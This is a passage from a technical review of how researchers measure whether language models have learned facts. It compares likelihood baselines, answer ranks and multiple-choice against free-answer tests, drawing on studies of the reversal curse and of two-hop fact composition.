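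Each run gave 30 scores for right names and 30 for wrong ones, which were compared using two statistical tests. A paired t-test checks whether the average difference within pairs is further from zero than chance variation would explain. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the full distributions of the two sets of scores, so it could detect a change that leaves the average unchanged, such as a large gain on a few facts and a small loss on the rest. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large if there were no real one, and researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

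| GPT-3 size (parameters) | Right name minus wrong name, three runs | Lowest p-value, t-test | Lowest p-value, Kolmogorov–Smirnov |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | −0.15, −0.43, −0.97 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 1.3 billion | −0.99, −0.28, −0.45 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| 6.7 billion | −0.80, −0.56, −0.94 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 175 billion | −0.19, −0.70, +0.28 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

None of the 24 tests found a significant difference. The run that came closest, with a p-value of 0.07, had the wrong names ahead. Larger models did not do consistently better than smaller ones, so there is no sign of a link that grows with size. The wrong names are needed as a baseline because absolute log-probabilities can vary widely between runs. In one of the 175-billion-parameter runs, the right names averaged −19.5, compared with about −10.5 and −10.9 in the other two. Taken alone, −19.5 would suggest that something had gone badly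 wrong with the right names, but the wrong names were almost as low in that run, at −18.8.

The wrong names scored higher in 11 of the 12 runs, by about half a unit on average. This could still be chance, because the runs share the same 30 facts and so are not 12 independent tests. The choice of wrong names may also explain it. Berglund and colleagues describe them only as random names from the fine-tuning set, which also contained 60 facts whose names appeared after descriptions. If some of the wrong names came from those facts, the model had been trained to produce them as answers, which would have raised their scores relative to the right names. That could hide a small real advantage for the right names, though not one large enough to make them stand out. With only 30 facts, the tests could also miss a small effect.

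A different experiment in the same paper avoids the problem by keeping the answer fixed and changing the question. It used Llama-7b and prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a set of numbers placed in front of the input. The researchers trained on 30 wordings of a single fact, that Daphne Barrington directed the film. They then measured the loss on her name after ten descriptions of the film, and again after descriptions that matched other people. Her general popularity is the same in both cases. Over ten random seeds the two losses were very similar, while the loss on new forward wordings was low. The test covers only one fact and uses an unusual kind of training, but it supports the result of the larger test.

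Berglund and colleagues also give a reason to expect a model that generalises well to raise the probability of the reversed sentence. People often express the same fact in both orders, so a text that says "A is B" makes it more likely that some other text says "B is A". A model trained only to predict text should learn this regularity, whether or not it does anything like logical deduction. If the reversed sentence gains no probability, the model has therefore failed at text prediction, the task it was trained on.

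### Composed questions and permuted answers

Balesni and colleagues applied the same reasoning to composed questions. They invented 693 triplets of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's birth city. For 450 triplets, the training data included the two separate facts and, to teach the model to join facts, the composed question answered both with and without a chain of thought. For the other 243, the training data included only the separate facts, and the composed questions served as the test. With 30 wordings of each question, the training set had 68,580 question-answer pairs. The names of people and cities were single tokens for Llama 3, so differences in answer length did not affect the comparison of probabilities.

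The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four answered the separate questions very well. They also did well on the new composed questions when they could write out the steps, but without a chain of thought their accuracy was at chance. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers restricted the output to cities that were answers in the test, so the models could not fail by replying in the wrong form. Random guessing among 243 cities would be right about 0.4% of the time.

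They could compute the loss on a chosen answer only for Llama and Qwen. As a baseline, they shuffled the correct cities among the test questions and measured the loss again. Both sets contain the same cities, so knowing which cities are common, or that the answer must be a city, can't give the right answers a lower loss than the shuffled ones. The two losses stayed almost identical throughout training. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the only evidence of failure is accuracy, so these models could still have a small preference for the right city.

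The team tried several ways to get the model to answer correctly without a chain of thought. Leaving out the worked chains of thought, or all the composed examples, made no difference. The model's layers process the input one after another, and the model has to find the spouse before it can look up the spouse's birthplace, so the marriage must be stored in an earlier layer than the birthplace. If facts landed in layers at random, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, so this problem alone would still leave accuracy at around 50%. Forcing the marriages into earlier layers and the birthplaces into later ones lowered the loss slightly, but it stayed close to chance. The team also added a training signal that rewarded the model for representing the spouse internally, which it learned to do for the training questions but not for new ones.

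Llama 3 8B did answer some composed questions correctly without a chain of thought when the two facts had appeared together. In one variant, each training document contained both facts of a triplet, in logical order. In another, the model was not fine-tuned, and the prompt contained both facts among ten unrelated triplets.

The same-document variant also showed the clearest disagreement between accuracy and likelihood. When the researchers separated the two facts with facts about three other triplets, accuracy fell but stayed above chance. With ten other triplets in between, accuracy dropped to chance, but the loss was still lower on the right answers than on random ones, so the model had learned something that accuracy didn't detect.

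The model could gain that advantage without joining two facts. Balesni and colleagues suggest that when "Russ" and "Showing" occur in the same document, in that order, training makes the first directly predictive of the second. The model could then favour Showing for a question about Russ without using Hay, the bridge entity. A lower loss therefore shows that the model has learned something about the pair, but not how it reaches the answer.

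A cleaner success came from combining a new fact with an old one, in a design adapted from Feng and colleagues. For example, Llama 3 8B learned that an invented person's favourite programming language is Scala, and was then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model already knew from pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 such datasets and 63 types of question, it correctly answered more than 99% of questions about the new facts and about 65% of those about the old ones. Without a chain of thought, it answered roughly 20% of the composed questions correctly, and its loss on them was well below the random-answer baseline. Accuracy would have been near 64% if the model had combined the facts whenever it knew both, so it combined them about a third of the time. Results varied considerably with the kind of fact.

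Balesni and colleagues conclude that models can compose two separately learned facts as long as one comes from pretraining. In their experiment, the invented fact always came first and the natural one second, so the results support a narrower claim. They don't fully explain why one fact has to come from pretraining, but they hypothesize that training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" teaches the model to produce Hay as an output, while the next step needs Hay as an input, and the two internal forms may not match.

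### A theorem that predicts zero advantage

A mathematical result on reversed facts depends on a similar split between inputs and outputs. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a much simplified transformer, the type of network used in language models. The network reads a person and a relation, such as "Alice" and "husband", and produces one name, "Bob". For the reversed question, it reads "Bob" and "wife", and the right answer is "Alice".

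The margin is the network's raw score for the right name minus its score for another name. A model turns raw scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by a shared total. This total cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another, so the margin equals the log-probability difference for a one-token answer. Ma and colleagues prove that after training on forward facts alone, the margin between Alice and every other wife is exactly zero.

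The proof needs strong assumptions. The network has a single layer, and its attention, which sets how much weight each input token gets, always weights the two tokens equally. Each person has an internal vector that shares nothing with anyone else's, and the vector for "wife" is the exact opposite of the vector for "husband". Training must continue to its limit in small steps. Under these conditions, an earlier theorem shows that training tends towards the weights with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of a matrix's size, among all those that fit the training facts securely. The proof also assumes that this solution is unique.

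The reason for the zero appears in a short calculation. Let l be the strength of the link from Alice as input to Bob as output, and g the strength of the reversed link, from Bob as input to Alice as output. Let f and m be the links from Alice to herself and from Bob to himself. The larger part of the nuclear norm is then proportional to

√(f² + g² + l² + m² + 2|fm − gl|)

Forward training requires l to be at least 1 and does not constrain f, m or g. With l = 1 and f = m = 0, the expression is 1 + |g|, which is smallest when g = 0. A reversed link would make the weights larger without improving the fit to any training example, so training does not produce one.

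Ma and colleagues then add examples that seem to carry no information, such as "The name of Bob is Bob", which they call the identity bridge. These examples require f and m to be at least 1 as well. With f = l = m = 1 and g between 0 and 1, the expression becomes √(4 + (1 − g)²), which is smallest when g = 1. The reversed link therefore now makes the weights smaller, and a second theorem shows that the right name gets a positive margin over every other name.

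They tested the idea on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with 100 randomly matched couples, and again with parents and children. Training on forward facts alone gave about zero accuracy on reversed questions, while adding examples raised this to about 50%. The simple form of the added examples failed, and the model often learned to repeat the name in the question instead. The successful form asked for "the wife of Alice's husband", with the answer "Alice", and repeated each forward fact six times. Accuracy was close to 100% for one-token names, which were numbers, and about 10% for three-token names. It also ranged from 12% to 55% depending on weight decay, a training setting that limits the size of the weights.

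The theorem is consistent with the flat likelihoods that Berglund and colleagues reported, but it does not prove that a real language model must behave this way, because real models have many layers, names that share tokens, and weights already shaped by pretraining. The result for forward training also covers only comparisons between names in the same group. Training could still make wives' names in general more or less probable than other words, which is a theoretical reason to use a baseline of names from the same set.

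The examples that fix the reversal failure train the model to answer "Alice" after a question about a wife, so their success doesn't show that the model had already learned the reversed fact from forward facts alone. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared training methods on four reversal tests and found that models succeeded only when training made them predict the entity they would later have to name. Their analysis of the models' internal representations suggested that even models that could answer in both directions stored the two directions as separate entries.

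### When accuracy and likelihood both fail

When both measurements are zero, the model gives the right answer no more probability than other names from the same set. This rules out a near miss, so a looser scoring rule or more samples will not uncover the fact.

This conclusion applies only to the question as asked, and only within the precision of the test. The models of Berglund and colleagues could still give the descriptions when asked about the names, and those of Balesni and colleagues could still give each fact separately and join them in writing. The information was in the weights, but training had not enabled the models to get directly from the reversed or composed question to the answer. Llama 3 8B could join a new fact to an old one without writing them out, so its failure with two new facts does not mean that it cannot join facts this way.

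Berglund and colleagues add that a model could have inferred the reversed fact without showing it, since training rewards it for predicting what people write, not for stating what is true. Output probabilities cannot show whether this happened. Ye and colleagues report that OLMo 2's internal states separated right from wrong on rare trained facts with a score of 84%, while the model expressed them correctly only 54% of the time, so a model's output can fail even when its internal states contain relevant information.

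## The rank of the right answer among candidates

Accuracy depends only on whether the right answer comes first, while a rank also counts how many wrong answers are ahead of it. The tester chooses a set of candidate answers, computes the probability the model gives each one after the question, and counts:

rank = 1 + number of wrong candidates more probable than the right answer

Rank doesn't depend on how far apart the candidates' probabilities are. The right answer ranks second whether it has a probability of 0.30 and its only stronger rival has 0.31, or it has 0.0001 and the rival has 0.9. With N candidates, the right answer ranks above (N − rank)/(N − 1) of the wrong ones. Gekhman and colleagues use this fraction as their pairwise score.

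The mean rank is the right answer's average position among the candidates over all questions. Hits@k is the share of questions on which the right answer is among the first k candidates. Hits@1 is therefore the model's accuracy when it has to choose from the candidates. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports Hits@1, as top-1 accuracy, for 1,165 science questions with four options each, with the options ranked by average log-probability per token.

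If N candidates are ranked at random, the right answer has a mean rank of (N + 1)/2 and Hits@k is k/N. These chance levels also hold for a model that ranks the candidates in the same order for every question, provided that each candidate is the right answer exactly once, because the right answers then take each rank from 1 to N once. If some candidates are the right answer more often than others, a model can score above chance by always ranking those candidates high. For example, if one city is the answer to half the questions, a model that always ranks it first has a Hits@1 of 50% without knowing anything about the people in the questions.

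### How a few bad cases move the mean

Suppose two models each answer ten questions, with 100 candidates per question. Model A ranks the right answer first on eight questions and 96th on the other two. Model B ranks it 20th on all ten.

| Summary | Model A | Model B | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rank | 20 | 20 | 50.5 |
| Median rank | 1 | 20 | 50.5 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
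| Hits@1 | 80% | 0% | 1% |
| Hits@10 | 80% | 0% | 10% |
| Hits@20 | 80% | 100% | 20% |

A model that has learned eight facts and missed two can have the same mean rank as a model with a weak preference for the right answer on every question. The first model's ranks add up to 200, and its two failures account for 192 of that. The median, the middle value when the ranks are in order, doesn't depend on how bad those failures are.

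The mean reciprocal rank averages 1/rank over the questions. Moving the right answer from second place to first adds 0.5 to a question's score, while moving it from 96th to 48th adds only about 0.01, so very bad ranks have little effect. But this measure can miss weak knowledge. Model B ranks the right answer well above the middle every time, but it scores the same 0.05 as a random order, which sometimes puts the right answer near the top. Model B's Hits@10 is even below chance. On reversed questions, where the right answer rarely comes first, a tester who reports only Hits@1 or the mean reciprocal rank could miss a real preference for the right answer.

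### Choosing the candidates

The same probabilities can give very different ranks, depending on which names are counted as candidates. In the invented film director example, Daphne Barrington ranked 4th among the 30 trained names but 16th among all names.

The candidate set can be the model's whole vocabulary. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens, so a token at rank 100 is in the top 0.1%. But most tokens could not begin a sensible answer, so this rank is only weak evidence that the model has learned the fact. A model that has learned only to answer the question with a city will rank the names of cities, including the right one, above almost everything else.

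A vocabulary ranking also orders single tokens, not whole answers. If the tester ranks only the first token of each answer, "Daphne" stands for Daphne Barrington and every other Daphne, so this works only if each answer begins with a different token.

A tester can also rank all entities of one type, such as every film director they can list. Famous names may then rank above the right name, even if the model has linked that name to the film. Ranking only the answers from the training set excludes these famous names but makes the task easier.

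Adding implausible candidates makes a rank look better. Suppose a question asks for a language, and the right answer ranks 10th among 20 languages, about what chance would give. The tester then adds 80 animals, and the model gives each of them a lower probability than any language. The right answer still ranks 10th, but chance would now give an average rank of 50.5 among the 100 candidates. The tester can avoid this by using only candidates of the right type, or by comparing the result with that of a model that knows only the type.

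### Right answers among the likeliest tokens

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) used vocabulary ranks in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* to test nine models on general knowledge, films and books. In one of their examples, a model names Seattle as the capital of Washington state but also gives a high probability to the right answer, Olympia. They defined Hits@k as the share of questions for which the right answer appears among the k most likely tokens. To handle answers that span several tokens, they counted a hit if any of the k tokens shared at least three consecutive characters with the right answer.

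On general-knowledge questions about the most popular tenth of entities, Llama 3 8B gave the right answer only 9.8% of the time under greedy decoding, but its Hits@k was far higher:

| Tokens considered | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits@k | 48.3% | 61.3% | 83.4% | 90.5% |

The paper's main text gives 57.9% for this model at k = 5, which matches none of the appendix values for the model's three popularity groups. The appendix gives 57.8% for the larger Llama 3 70B, so the main text may report the wrong model's result.

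The matching rule makes these scores hard to interpret. For example, the token "the" would count as a hit for "Netherlands". Each of the 100 tokens could match by accident, so many hits may have nothing to do with the fact. Tao and colleagues give no chance level, which a random-answer baseline would have supplied. The smallest model, Qwen2 1.5B, had a Hits@100 of 75.3% and an accuracy of 1.2%.

Llama 3 8B and 70B had almost the same Hits@100, at 90.5% and 92.1%. Tao and colleagues conclude that a larger model does not necessarily have a richer memory. The scores could also be this close because the matching criterion is so loose that nearly every question passes.

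In a more direct test, the researchers used a prompt that told the models to reply "unsure" if they didn't know the answer. When a model did so, they removed "unsure", empty strings, very short tokens and common function words from the list of most likely tokens, added the top remaining token to the prompt and let the model continue. On the same questions, accuracy rose from 9.8% to 13.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 11.2% to 23.0% for Llama 3 70B, but only from 16.5% to 16.7% for Mistral 7B. So the models sometimes replied "unsure" when they could have given the right answer, but far less often than a Hits@100 of 90.5% suggests. The nine models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

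### A trained fact joined to an old one

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, used a much smaller candidate set to test two-step questions. They fine-tuned OLMo-7b on 20 facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo", with invented names and real cities. They prompted the model with "The people in the city John Doe is from speak" and computed the probability of each possible continuation. To answer correctly, the model had to combine the new fact with one it knew from pretraining, that people in Tokyo speak Japanese.

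The candidates were the 20 languages that were correct answers in the test, one for each of the 20 people. In a second dataset, the new fact was the second step. For example, the model learned that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe, and the test asked for the mayor of the city that contains Senso-ji temple. The candidates in that dataset were the 20 invented names.

Feng and colleagues count ranks from zero, so their figures give the average number of wrong candidates ahead of the right one. Adding one gives the average rank counted from one. Random ordering would give an average of 9.5.

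| What the model had to complete | Ahead before training | Ahead after training |
|---|---|---|
| The city where a person lives (trained fact) | 9.20 | 0.00 |
| The language of that person's city | 9.25 | 0.00 |
| The mayor of a city (trained fact) | 9.10 | 0.00 |
| The mayor of the city with a given landmark | 9.50 | 1.80 |

Feng and colleagues do not report exact-match accuracy. An average rank of 0.00 means that the right language came first among the 20 candidates every time, so accuracy would be 100% if the model could reply only with one of those languages. Greedy decoding might still produce a different answer, because a word outside the list could have been more probable.

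Accuracy is even harder to infer from the figure of 1.80, which amounts to 36 wrong candidates in total ahead of the right answers over 20 questions. If two questions account for all of them, with 19 and 17 wrong names ahead, the other 18 right answers rank first and Hits@1 is 90%. If every question has one or two wrong names ahead, Hits@1 is zero.

A perfect rank also doesn't prove that the model reasoned through the city. If training made the model treat "John Doe" much like "Tokyo", everything associated with Tokyo would become more probable, including Japanese. Since the other candidates are all languages too, that would be enough to put Japanese first. Feng and colleagues looked for evidence of two separate steps by restoring the original weights in some of the network's layers after training. With the first 24 layers restored, the average number of languages ahead of the right one rose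 from 0.00 to 8.40. With the last eight restored, it stayed at 0.00. For the mayor questions, restoring the early layers barely changed the average (1.85), while restoring the late ones raised it to 6.30.

This fits a process in which the network looks up the first fact in its early layers and the second in its late ones. The researchers then repeated the training with some layers fixed from the start. Whichever layers they fixed, the model ranked the right city first when asked directly where a person lived. But when only the late layers could learn, an average of 6.50 languages ranked ahead of the right one, compared with 0.10 when only the early layers could learn. Two models can therefore do equally well on the trained fact and very differently on a question that uses it.

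The results depend on the training settings. With a learning rate about three times higher, OLMo-7b appeared to learn the facts equally well but ranked the right answers to the composed questions much lower. Feng and colleagues focused on the settings where joining facts worked most reliably, so their results show what is possible, not what a typical fine-tuning run would produce. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B could all do the language task at some learning rates. They did worse on the mayor task, though the ranks of the right answers still improved clearly.

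### Good ranks from mere association

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, adapted this design to test whether a model needs a real connection between a fact and its implication. They used 100 invented names and five pairs of attributes at a time, such as five cities and their languages. The training data included every person's city but the languages of only 20 people, four from each city. They then tested the model on the languages of the other 80.

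In the other versions, the pairs had no causal link. One matched cities with the wrong languages, so that people who lived in Paris spoke Mandarin. Another matched countries of birth with programming languages, so that people born in Brazil coded in Assembly. The training data didn't include the fact that a new person from Brazil coded in Assembly, and being from Brazil is no reason to. Huang and colleagues therefore call a model's preference for Assembly a hallucination, even though Assembly is the right answer on their test.

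The candidates were all ten attributes, for example five countries and five programming languages. Ranks are again counted from zero, so a random ordering gives the right answer an average rank of 4.5, while a model that knows only that the answer must be a programming language gives it an average rank of 2.0. The figures below are averages over three training runs.

| Model | City and real language | City and wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and disliked colour | Sport and music |
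|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

With real languages, the models ranked the right answer almost perfectly. They also did better than the rank of 2.0 expected from knowing only the type of answer in 17 of the 20 results for arbitrary pairs. Some of these gains are small, and a few results varied widely between runs, such as the 4.55 for Qwen 2, which has a standard error of 2.33. Huang and colleagues also tried six learning rates for each model and type of pair and kept the one with the best rank on the test questions, which makes all the figures look somewhat better.

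A good rank can therefore reflect an association that the model learned from examples about four other people. This also weakens the evidence in the column for real languages, because those models were trained on examples of people who lived in Paris and spoke French. Their answers may depend on what they had learned about Paris earlier, on these examples, or on both. Feng and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem because its training data never mentioned a language.

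Models also learned arbitrary associations about real people. Huang and colleagues took 500 people from PopQA, a set of factual questions, and randomly matched ten birthplaces with ten sports. Half of the people appeared in training with both. For the rest, the five models ranked between 0.68 and 3.30 wrong candidates ahead of the assigned sport on average. If the candidates were again all 20 attributes, a model that knew only that the answer was a sport would average 4.5. Llama 3's result of 2.29 is very uncertain, with a standard error of 4.26.

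They also prove a theorem about why this happens, using a transformer with one layer and simplified attention. Suppose that, for each city, m people appear in training with their language and n people without it. Under the theorem's conditions, training leads to weights that give the right language a higher raw score than any other answer, by a margin of at least

min(√(m/n), 1)

on a scale where the margin on the training examples is at least 1. With four people in one group and 16 in the other, as in the experiments, this is √(4/16) = 0.5. Any positive margin puts the right answer first, so in this simple network even one example per city is enough. The theorem makes no use of what the words mean, so it applies to Assembly as much as to French.

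In the theorem of Ma and colleagues, the tendency towards weights with a small nuclear norm leaves reversed facts without a margin. Here it has the opposite effect, because people who live in the same city can share a pattern in the weights, and the pattern that links some of them to a language then links the others to it too.

### Metric or prior knowledge?

Feng and colleagues reported success, but in the two-hop study by Balesni and colleagues, models failed to join two invented facts. The choice of metric could explain the different results, since the first experiment measured rank among 20 candidates and the second measured accuracy and loss.

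Balesni and colleagues, however, restricted Llama 3 8B's replies to the 243 cities in the test, so its accuracy was the same as Hits@1 with 243 candidates. The model had higher accuracy and lower loss when one of the two facts came from pretraining than when both were new, so that difference does not depend on a change of metric.

The choice of metric affects how complete a success looks. Llama 3 8B correctly answered only a minority of the composed questions that included one old fact, while OLMo-7b ranked every right language first. The OLMo-7b result comes from one type of question, with 20 candidate answers and a favourable learning rate. Balesni and colleagues warn that the experiment covers too few types of entity to support a broad conclusion.

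The known fact doesn't have to come from pretraining either. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues randomly paired 20 cities with 20 animals and invented two verbs, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained OLMo-7b on both kinds of sentence for 80 people, then on only the first kind for 20 new people. The model ranked the new people's correct animals much higher if it had learned the original 80 people's cities before or alongside their animals than if it had learned all the animals first. It learned every training sentence in both cases.

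They then isolated the change in weights when a model that already knew the cities learned the animals, and added it to a copy of the model that had learned different cities for the same people. The average number of animals ranked ahead of the right one fell from 9.13 to 1.13. In a control using the change from a model that had learned the animals without first learning the cities, the average was 8.38. The successful change seems to contain a reusable step from city to animal, which the model had learned entirely during fine-tuning.

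In that experiment, however, the model had already practised the step from Tokyo to the tiger in examples about other people. In the test items of Balesni and colleagues, the model had seen Hay's birthplace only as the answer to a direct question. Facts from pretraining may be easier to combine because the model has already seen them used in many ways, not only as answers. Feng and colleagues similarly propose that models learn to use stored facts when they encounter the implications of facts they already know.

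A model that knows each fact well can still fail to combine them. *Composition Collapse* (2026) tested models on questions about dates and times, after checking that they reliably knew the separate facts. Between 15% and 44% of the cases that passed a looser check failed this stricter one, so some apparent failures to combine facts are failures to know them. But when Qwen2.5 7B received invented facts in its prompt, combining them was still the main difficulty.

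The evidence therefore supports a difference between new and familiar facts that isn't caused by the metric, but it doesn't settle whether the difference comes from familiarity itself or from practice in using the fact. A cleaner test would train one group of models on two invented facts and another on one invented fact and one familiar one. It would keep the number of candidates, the amount of training and the type of question the same, vary whether the second fact had served as an intermediate step, and report both rank and unrestricted accuracy.

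## Multiple-choice tests and why they can contradict free answers

In a multiple-choice test, the prompt lists several possible answers with the question, and the model is asked to choose one. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked who directed "A Journey Through Time" and offered four names: Daphne Barrington, Mallory Blackwood, Fallon Huxley and Cora Bellingham. Because the right name is in the prompt, the model has a way to answer that isn't available with a free question.

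A model trained on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" has learned to recall the film from the name, but answering the reversed question freely requires recalling the name from the film. A multiple-choice question lists the names, so the model can instead recall what it learned about each person, in the order of training, and look for the description that matches the question.

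Suppose the model gives the film's description a probability of 0.5 after Barrington's name and 0.001 after each of the other three. If the four names are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

P(Barrington | description, options) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 3 × 0.001) ≈ 0.99

A network might not do this calculation, but the forward probabilities contain all the information needed for it. The network can therefore score well on multiple choice without any link from the film to the name.

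This route works only if the options are printed. In the likelihood test of Berglund and colleagues, the model was given only the film and showed no preference for the right name. A model can therefore fail that test and still choose the right name from a printed list.

### The same question with and without options

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned six chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, three times each, on fictitious celebrities from Berglund and colleagues. The training data combined 30 people whose names came before their descriptions and 30 whose descriptions came first. The models then had to give the description from the name and the name from the description, both as free answers and as multiple choice with four options. The wrong options were drawn at random from the same group of 30, so all four options were equally familiar from training.

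They scored free answers by the share of the reference answer's words that appeared in the reply, so a right first name with a wrong surname would earn half credit. For multiple choice, a program checked whether the written reply contained the right option. These are the averages for Llama 3 8B:

| Order in training | Question asks for | Direction | Free answer | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
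| Name, then description | Description | Forward | 94.4% | 71.8% |
| Name, then description | Name | Reversed | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description, then name | Name | Forward | 86.1% | 31.4% |
| Description, then name | Description | Reversed | 4.9% | 28.1% |

When names came first in training, the model almost never produced the right name but usually chose it from a list. When descriptions came first, it usually produced the right name but chose it from a list only slightly more often than the 25% expected from guessing. A tester who used only free answers would conclude that the model could name people in the second group but not the first, and one who used only multiple choice would conclude the opposite.

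Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in all six models. On name-first facts, the models chose the right name 64.8% to 78.3% of the time, although their free answers scored at most 3.9%. On description-first facts, their free answers scored at least 84.6%, but they chose the right option only 22.3% to 31.4% of the time. Llama 3 70B did no better at multiple choice on the description-first facts, scoring 26.7% with options and 95.8% in free answers. Results were similar for invented novels, with titles in place of names and plots in place of descriptions.

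The same models did well on multiple-choice questions about name-first facts, and their MMLU scores changed by no more than two points after fine-tuning, so the failure is not a general inability to handle the format. Training on the description-first facts alone for 20 passes through the data instead of three still left the multiple-choice scores close to guessing.

A model can recall a fact and still fail to recognise it among options, so a low multiple-choice score doesn't show that the model can't state the fact. On the forward questions, the model did worse with options than without them in both groups. It scored 71.8% with options and 94.4% without them on name-first facts, and the loss on description-first facts was more than 50 points.

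### Do models start from names?

Recalling forward from the options explains the 78.3%, but not the 31.4%. On the description-first facts, the model could have recalled the name from the description in the question, as it does in free answers, and then looked for it in the list. Lin and colleagues propose that models have a "thinking bias" toward starting from the names in a question about a person and recalling facts about them. This fails for description-first facts, because a model that has only learned to go from descriptions to names can recall almost nothing from a name.

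To look for this bias, they had four of the models write down the most relevant fact they knew before choosing an option, and counted how often that fact had a name as its subject. For description-first facts, the share was 70.5% to 89.0% on questions that gave a description and asked for the name. They repeated the count with the original chat models and 149 real celebrities, all of whom the models could name from their descriptions without being given options. Here 90.9% to 98.0% of the recalled facts had a name as their subject.

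For example, Llama 2 13B had seen in training that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" was Uriah Hawthorne. Asked to choose the composer from four names, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed the work, and then chose Pendleton. It had attached the question's description to a name from the options.

The counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because most English sentences about people start with the person. Lin and colleagues sampled 16,400 Wikipedia articles and found that a name was the subject of 76.9% of the valid sentences that contained one. They suggest that this imbalance in training text causes the bias. But it could also mean that a model writes "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer" after finding Hawthorne through the description, in which case the order of the written sentence would be weak evidence of the order of the search.

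The models' accuracy after writing out a fact supports this doubt. The table gives their scores on questions that asked them to choose a name:

| Model | Name first, direct choice | Name first, after writing a fact | Description first, direct choice | Description first, after writing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64.8% | 56.5% | 26.8% | 42.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 70.3% | 48.9% | 27.8% | 44.0% |
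| Vicuna 7B | 71.2% | 60.2% | 28.8% | 47.8% |
| Vicuna 13B | 72.3% | 33.0% | 24.8% | 27.7% |

Lin and colleagues describe these results as similar to those without the written step, since name-first facts still do better. But the gap between name-first and description-first facts shrank from 38–48 points to 5–14. On the description-first facts, Llama 2 13B began its reply with a name 89.0% of the time. If it had guessed among the four options in all of those replies and got all the others right, it would have scored about 33%. It scored 44.0%, so it must have used what it had learned in some of the replies that began with a name.

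In these tests, which asked for a name, writing a fact first also lowered all four models' scores on the name-first facts. A likely reason is that the prompt asks for a single fact, so the model must choose one name before it has compared all four names. When it answers directly, it can use the whole list. Writing a fact first helped most when the question gave one name and asked the model to choose the description. In that test, Llama 2 7B improved from 65.3% to 97.3% on name-first facts.

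Two other findings fit the hypothesis better. Lin and colleagues measured how strongly each part of the prompt influenced the chosen answer inside the network, and names had more influence than descriptions in the middle and later layers. They also replaced the names with long ones such as "Archibald Wolfgang Montgomery Beauregard Fitzwilliam the Third", which averaged 21.8 tokens, compared with 19.2 for the descriptions. Two Llama 2 models still chose the right name more than half of the time when names came first in training, and 23.0% to 28.2% of the time when descriptions did. The shorter length of names therefore does not cause the asymmetry.

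Another possible cause is that the model must do two things at once. To answer a description-first question, it must recall the name and then find it in the list. This resembles the composed questions of Balesni and colleagues, who suspected that a name learned as an output may not work as the input to the next step. This could explain why choosing is harder than answering freely, but it doesn't explain the difference between the groups on its own. Name-first facts require the same two steps when the question gives a name and the options are descriptions, and Llama 3 8B chose correctly 71.8% of the time there. Explaining the difference still seems to require some special role for names.

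Training on multiple-choice questions didn't remove the problem either. The researchers added a new group of description-first people to the training data, along with multiple-choice questions and answers about them. The models could then answer differently worded questions about the new group, but their scores on the original people stayed close to chance.

### The rival explanation by co-occurrence

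A model might also choose the right name because the name and the description appeared in the same training documents, without having learned what connects them. Lin and colleagues raise this objection in a footnote and reply that their results on description-first facts, and the facts their models wrote out, suggest this explanation is "not the full picture".

The first half of the reply is strong. Every name in both groups appeared with its description in 30 wordings, so an association that ignored order would help both groups equally, and Llama 3 8B would not score 78.3% on one and 31.4% on the other. The second half is weaker because the written facts may reflect the usual form of English sentences.

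The reply doesn't rule out a one-way association, in which the name makes the words of the description more likely. Forward recall requires only this kind of association, and a model that has it should also succeed when the options are names from the name-first group. The result therefore doesn't establish Lin and colleagues' larger claim that the models understand that "A is B" and "B is A" are equivalent, because a model could match each name's description to the question without treating the two statements as the same fact.

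The description-first group also counts against that claim. When the question gives a name and the options are descriptions, the model could recall a name from each description and match it to the question, as it seems to do with names in the other group, but it scored 28.1%. If training had given the model a fact it could use in either direction, the order of the training sentence shouldn't matter this much.

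### Recall and recognition of Wikipedia facts

Calderon and colleagues study recognition with a much larger test on real facts. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. Each fact comes with two tasks that test whether the model has encoded it, four free questions (two direct and two reverse), and a multiple-choice version of each free question.

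A language model wrote the questions, and a second step used web search to discard any with several possible answers. Each direction has one wording close to the source and one that is more conversational. Calderon and colleagues put these questions to 13 models from Google and OpenAI, from the small Gemma 3 1B to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Both companies have since released newer models.

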